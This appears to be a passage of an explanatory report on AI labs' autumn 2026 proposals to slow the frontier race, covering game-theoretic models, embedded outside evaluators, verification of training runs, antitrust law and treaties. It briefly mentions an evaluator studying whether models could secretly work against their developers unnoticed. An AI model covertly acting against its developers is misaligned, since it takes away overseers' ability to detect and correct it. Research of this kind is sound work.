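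Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. A close race makes cooperation harder because a lab gains more by exploiting a rival that slows down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all close to the lead in autumn 2026.

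### Races with no finish line

The race in the 2013 model happens once and has a winner. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, with companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead. A lab that breaks an agreement can then expect its rivals to stop cooperating later. That threat can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, in which each lab does best by cooperating if the others do.

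They also cite research suggesting that races with no end point tend to produce one dominant company, and that the leading company has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. This supports letting a careful lab get far ahead, though outsiders would need to be confident that it would stay careful once it had no serious rivals.

Very fast progress brings back the original problem, because a lab that expects its next model to start runaway self-improvement may not expect a later round in which rivals could punish it. Cooperation is therefore easier while labs expect to compete for years, and hardest just before the most dangerous step.

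### How many labs have to keep their word?

Suppose three labs make an agreement, and each has a 0.8 probability of keeping it, independently of the others. The probability that all three keep it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

| Labs in the agreement | Chance that all keep it | Chance that all of one lab's rivals keep it | Reliability each rival needs for that chance to reach two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
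| 3 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

Even in the three-lab case, a lab that needs to be two-thirds confident that all its rivals will slow down would fall just short of that confidence and refuse to slow down itself. The other labs can do the same calculation, and once they realise that it might refuse, they have less reason to slow down. An agreement can therefore fail before it starts, even if each lab is fairly reliable.

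The labs' decisions are probably not independent, because they face many of the same pressures. A frightening incident could lead them all to keep the agreement, while a new government wanting faster progress could make them all abandon it. If they tend to act together, the chance that all nine keep their word is higher than 0.13, and could in theory be as high as 0.8. But when such an agreement fails, it is more likely to fail completely, since each lab that leaves gives the others a reason to follow.

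The labs also aren't equally reliable. If one of five has only a 0.1 chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five do falls from 0.33 to 0.04. An agreement that ends whenever one lab breaks it would therefore be badly designed. A better one would let the other labs continue the agreement for a while if the lab that broke it was far behind.

### The offers of autumn 2026

Most of the lab heads' offers to slow down depend on conditions that others must help meet, such as shared standards and government support. Amodei adds that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to stop Chinese labs from copying American models.

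Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Leaders in an assurance game want to slow down, but not alone, so they would make conditional offers. A leader who preferred to race could make the same offer if he expected the conditions not to be met. An offer would reveal more about the leader's intentions if it specified which labs had to do what, and by when.

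The condition about China is especially hard to satisfy. Amodei is asking Beijing to accept limits while China is behind and can't buy the best chips. A joint slowdown on those terms might look worse to a Chinese official than continuing the race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Alberto also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

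The two governments have since moved slightly closer. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give each side some practice in trusting the other's reports, though it wouldn't limit anyone's AI development.

Meta's refusal matters more the closer Meta is to the leading labs. By Epoch AI's measure, it was about seven months behind in July, which would let the three leading labs slow down for a few months without Meta overtaking them. But Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had reached the frontier. If he was right, Meta could overtake them almost as soon as they stopped.

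Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing models after their leaders endorsed pacing. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says one of its new models, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

These labs didn't break an agreement, because they hadn't signed one. Amodei also wrote in his September essay that pacing means taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard models, not halting training. Any lab can release a model and say it took adequate time. Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is unclear, it may be hard to tell whether a company has broken it, so the other companies don't know when to respond.

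The labs also held some things back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra and the training of Anthropic's next model. Labs might do this because they want to slow down but don't trust each other, or because they want to race while protecting their reputations.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Labs don't need to trust their rivals as much if someone independent can tell them what those rivals are doing. Providing that information is one purpose of embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

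Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

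Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other labs, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks don't choose their examiners, who work for an agency that can punish the bank. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish a criticism but can't stop a training run.

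### What OpenAI has allowed so far

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi describes the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
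- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what goes on inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

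Under these arrangements, OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than its employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

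OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

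The programme could still find serious problems with OpenAI's models, but it can't yet reassure a rival that OpenAI is slowing down. METR's work at Anthropic, which is mainly about risk rather than speed, can't do that either. To verify a slowdown, an evaluator would need to know how much computing power a lab uses and how it trains its models. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats some of these details as trade secrets.

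An evaluator could see the details and tell rivals only whether the lab had kept within the limit. That would protect the lab's secrets and avoid much of the problem in the 2013 model, where teams take more risks because they know how close their rivals are. METR works with both companies, but its arrangements with them don't seem suited to this role. Its team at Anthropic can't share that work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and its current task at OpenAI covers a single run.

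### Checking training runs

Evaluators need a lab's permission, and a Chinese lab is unlikely to let an American evaluator work in its offices. Where countries distrust each other, inspectors would need ways to check a training run without seeing the lab's code or relying on its word.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up the development of such technology. They aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think it will be impossible to do well without preparation.

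Large training runs use a lot of chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. But limiting computing power only partly limits progress. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a lab can get three times as much from the same computing power a year later. A lab might also hide a training run by describing it as ordinary work for customers or dividing it between several sites.

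The approach that Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer would be even harder to check. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage labs to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer. Inspectors would have to know what thousands of researchers and AI agents were working on, and one experiment can advance both kinds of work.

### Antitrust, law and treaties

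A voluntary agreement between the leading labs could also be illegal. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from colluding at their customers' expense, for example by fixing prices. If three companies agreed to delay better products, a court might consider that collusion too, even if they were sincerely worried about safety. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

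Askell and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, and can do joint research if it complies with antitrust law. The law is likely to cause the most trouble for the part of an agreement that would slow the race, because a limit on speed is harder to defend than a shared safety test. Congress could grant an exemption, but a badly written one would let the leading companies coordinate to their own benefit and hurt smaller rivals.

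Regulation can work where trust can't, because it changes what a lab gains by racing. If the government fined any lab that races by 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma from the payoff table, racing would be worth 3 when the other lab slows down and 0 when the other lab races. Slowing down would still be worth 4 and 0 in those two cases, so a lab would do better by slowing down if there were any chance that its rival would too.

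If inspectors catch only half the violations, the expected fine is 1, and racing is worth 4 or 1 depending on what the other lab does. In both cases racing is at least as good as slowing down, so a law needs either good inspection or much larger fines.

Laws can fail in other ways. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can move to countries with weaker rules. Brivael Le Pogam, the entrepreneur who called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about how to control the officials who could switch it off. An official could use that power to favour one company, or fail to use it when a model is dangerous.

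American law doesn't bind Chinese labs either. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how much delay Congress can impose without China's agreement. Suppose Congress made labs wait 90 days before using each new model for AI research. If each model would have doubled the speed of research, two waits would use up a six-month lead.

American labs could slow down by several months without China doing the same, but probably not by several years. A treaty could remove that limit, but it would need the strongest verification, because each government would be trusting a rival with its security. Amodei expects talks with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

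### Does it matter who leads the leading lab?

Amodei believes that developers' decisions largely determine how dangerous AI will be. On this view, the character of the people running the leading lab matters more than almost anything else. The race model supports the opposite view. Every team in it fears disaster equally and nobody is malicious, but the chance of disaster is still at least 50% with two teams, an enmity of 1 and the values in the table.

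Competition seems to explain much of what the labs have in common. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their safety promises depend more on their rivals, and released new models in the autumn after endorsing a slower pace. Replacing either chief executive with someone equally concerned might not have changed those decisions.

Anthropic lets METR publish without approval, while OpenAI gives its evaluators short, narrow tasks. Competition doesn't explain this difference, because the two companies face similar pressures. Both initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. The difference may come from how much their leaders care about outside scrutiny, though OpenAI's lawsuits also give it reasons to be secretive.

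To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues usually treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A leader who thinks competition makes character irrelevant will expect every rival to race, and so will race too.

A leader's character matters more when competition allows time to act cautiously. Models have typically held the top spot for about seven weeks, so a careful leader could usually pause for about that long. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but a careful leader acting alone can't provide that much time. A leader's support for inspectors and binding laws may therefore reduce the risk more than a willingness to pause alone.

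How careful the leading lab can be also depends on the lab in second place. In the two-team example, a leader with the same lead and the same fears could be twice as careful if the follower also feared a disaster.
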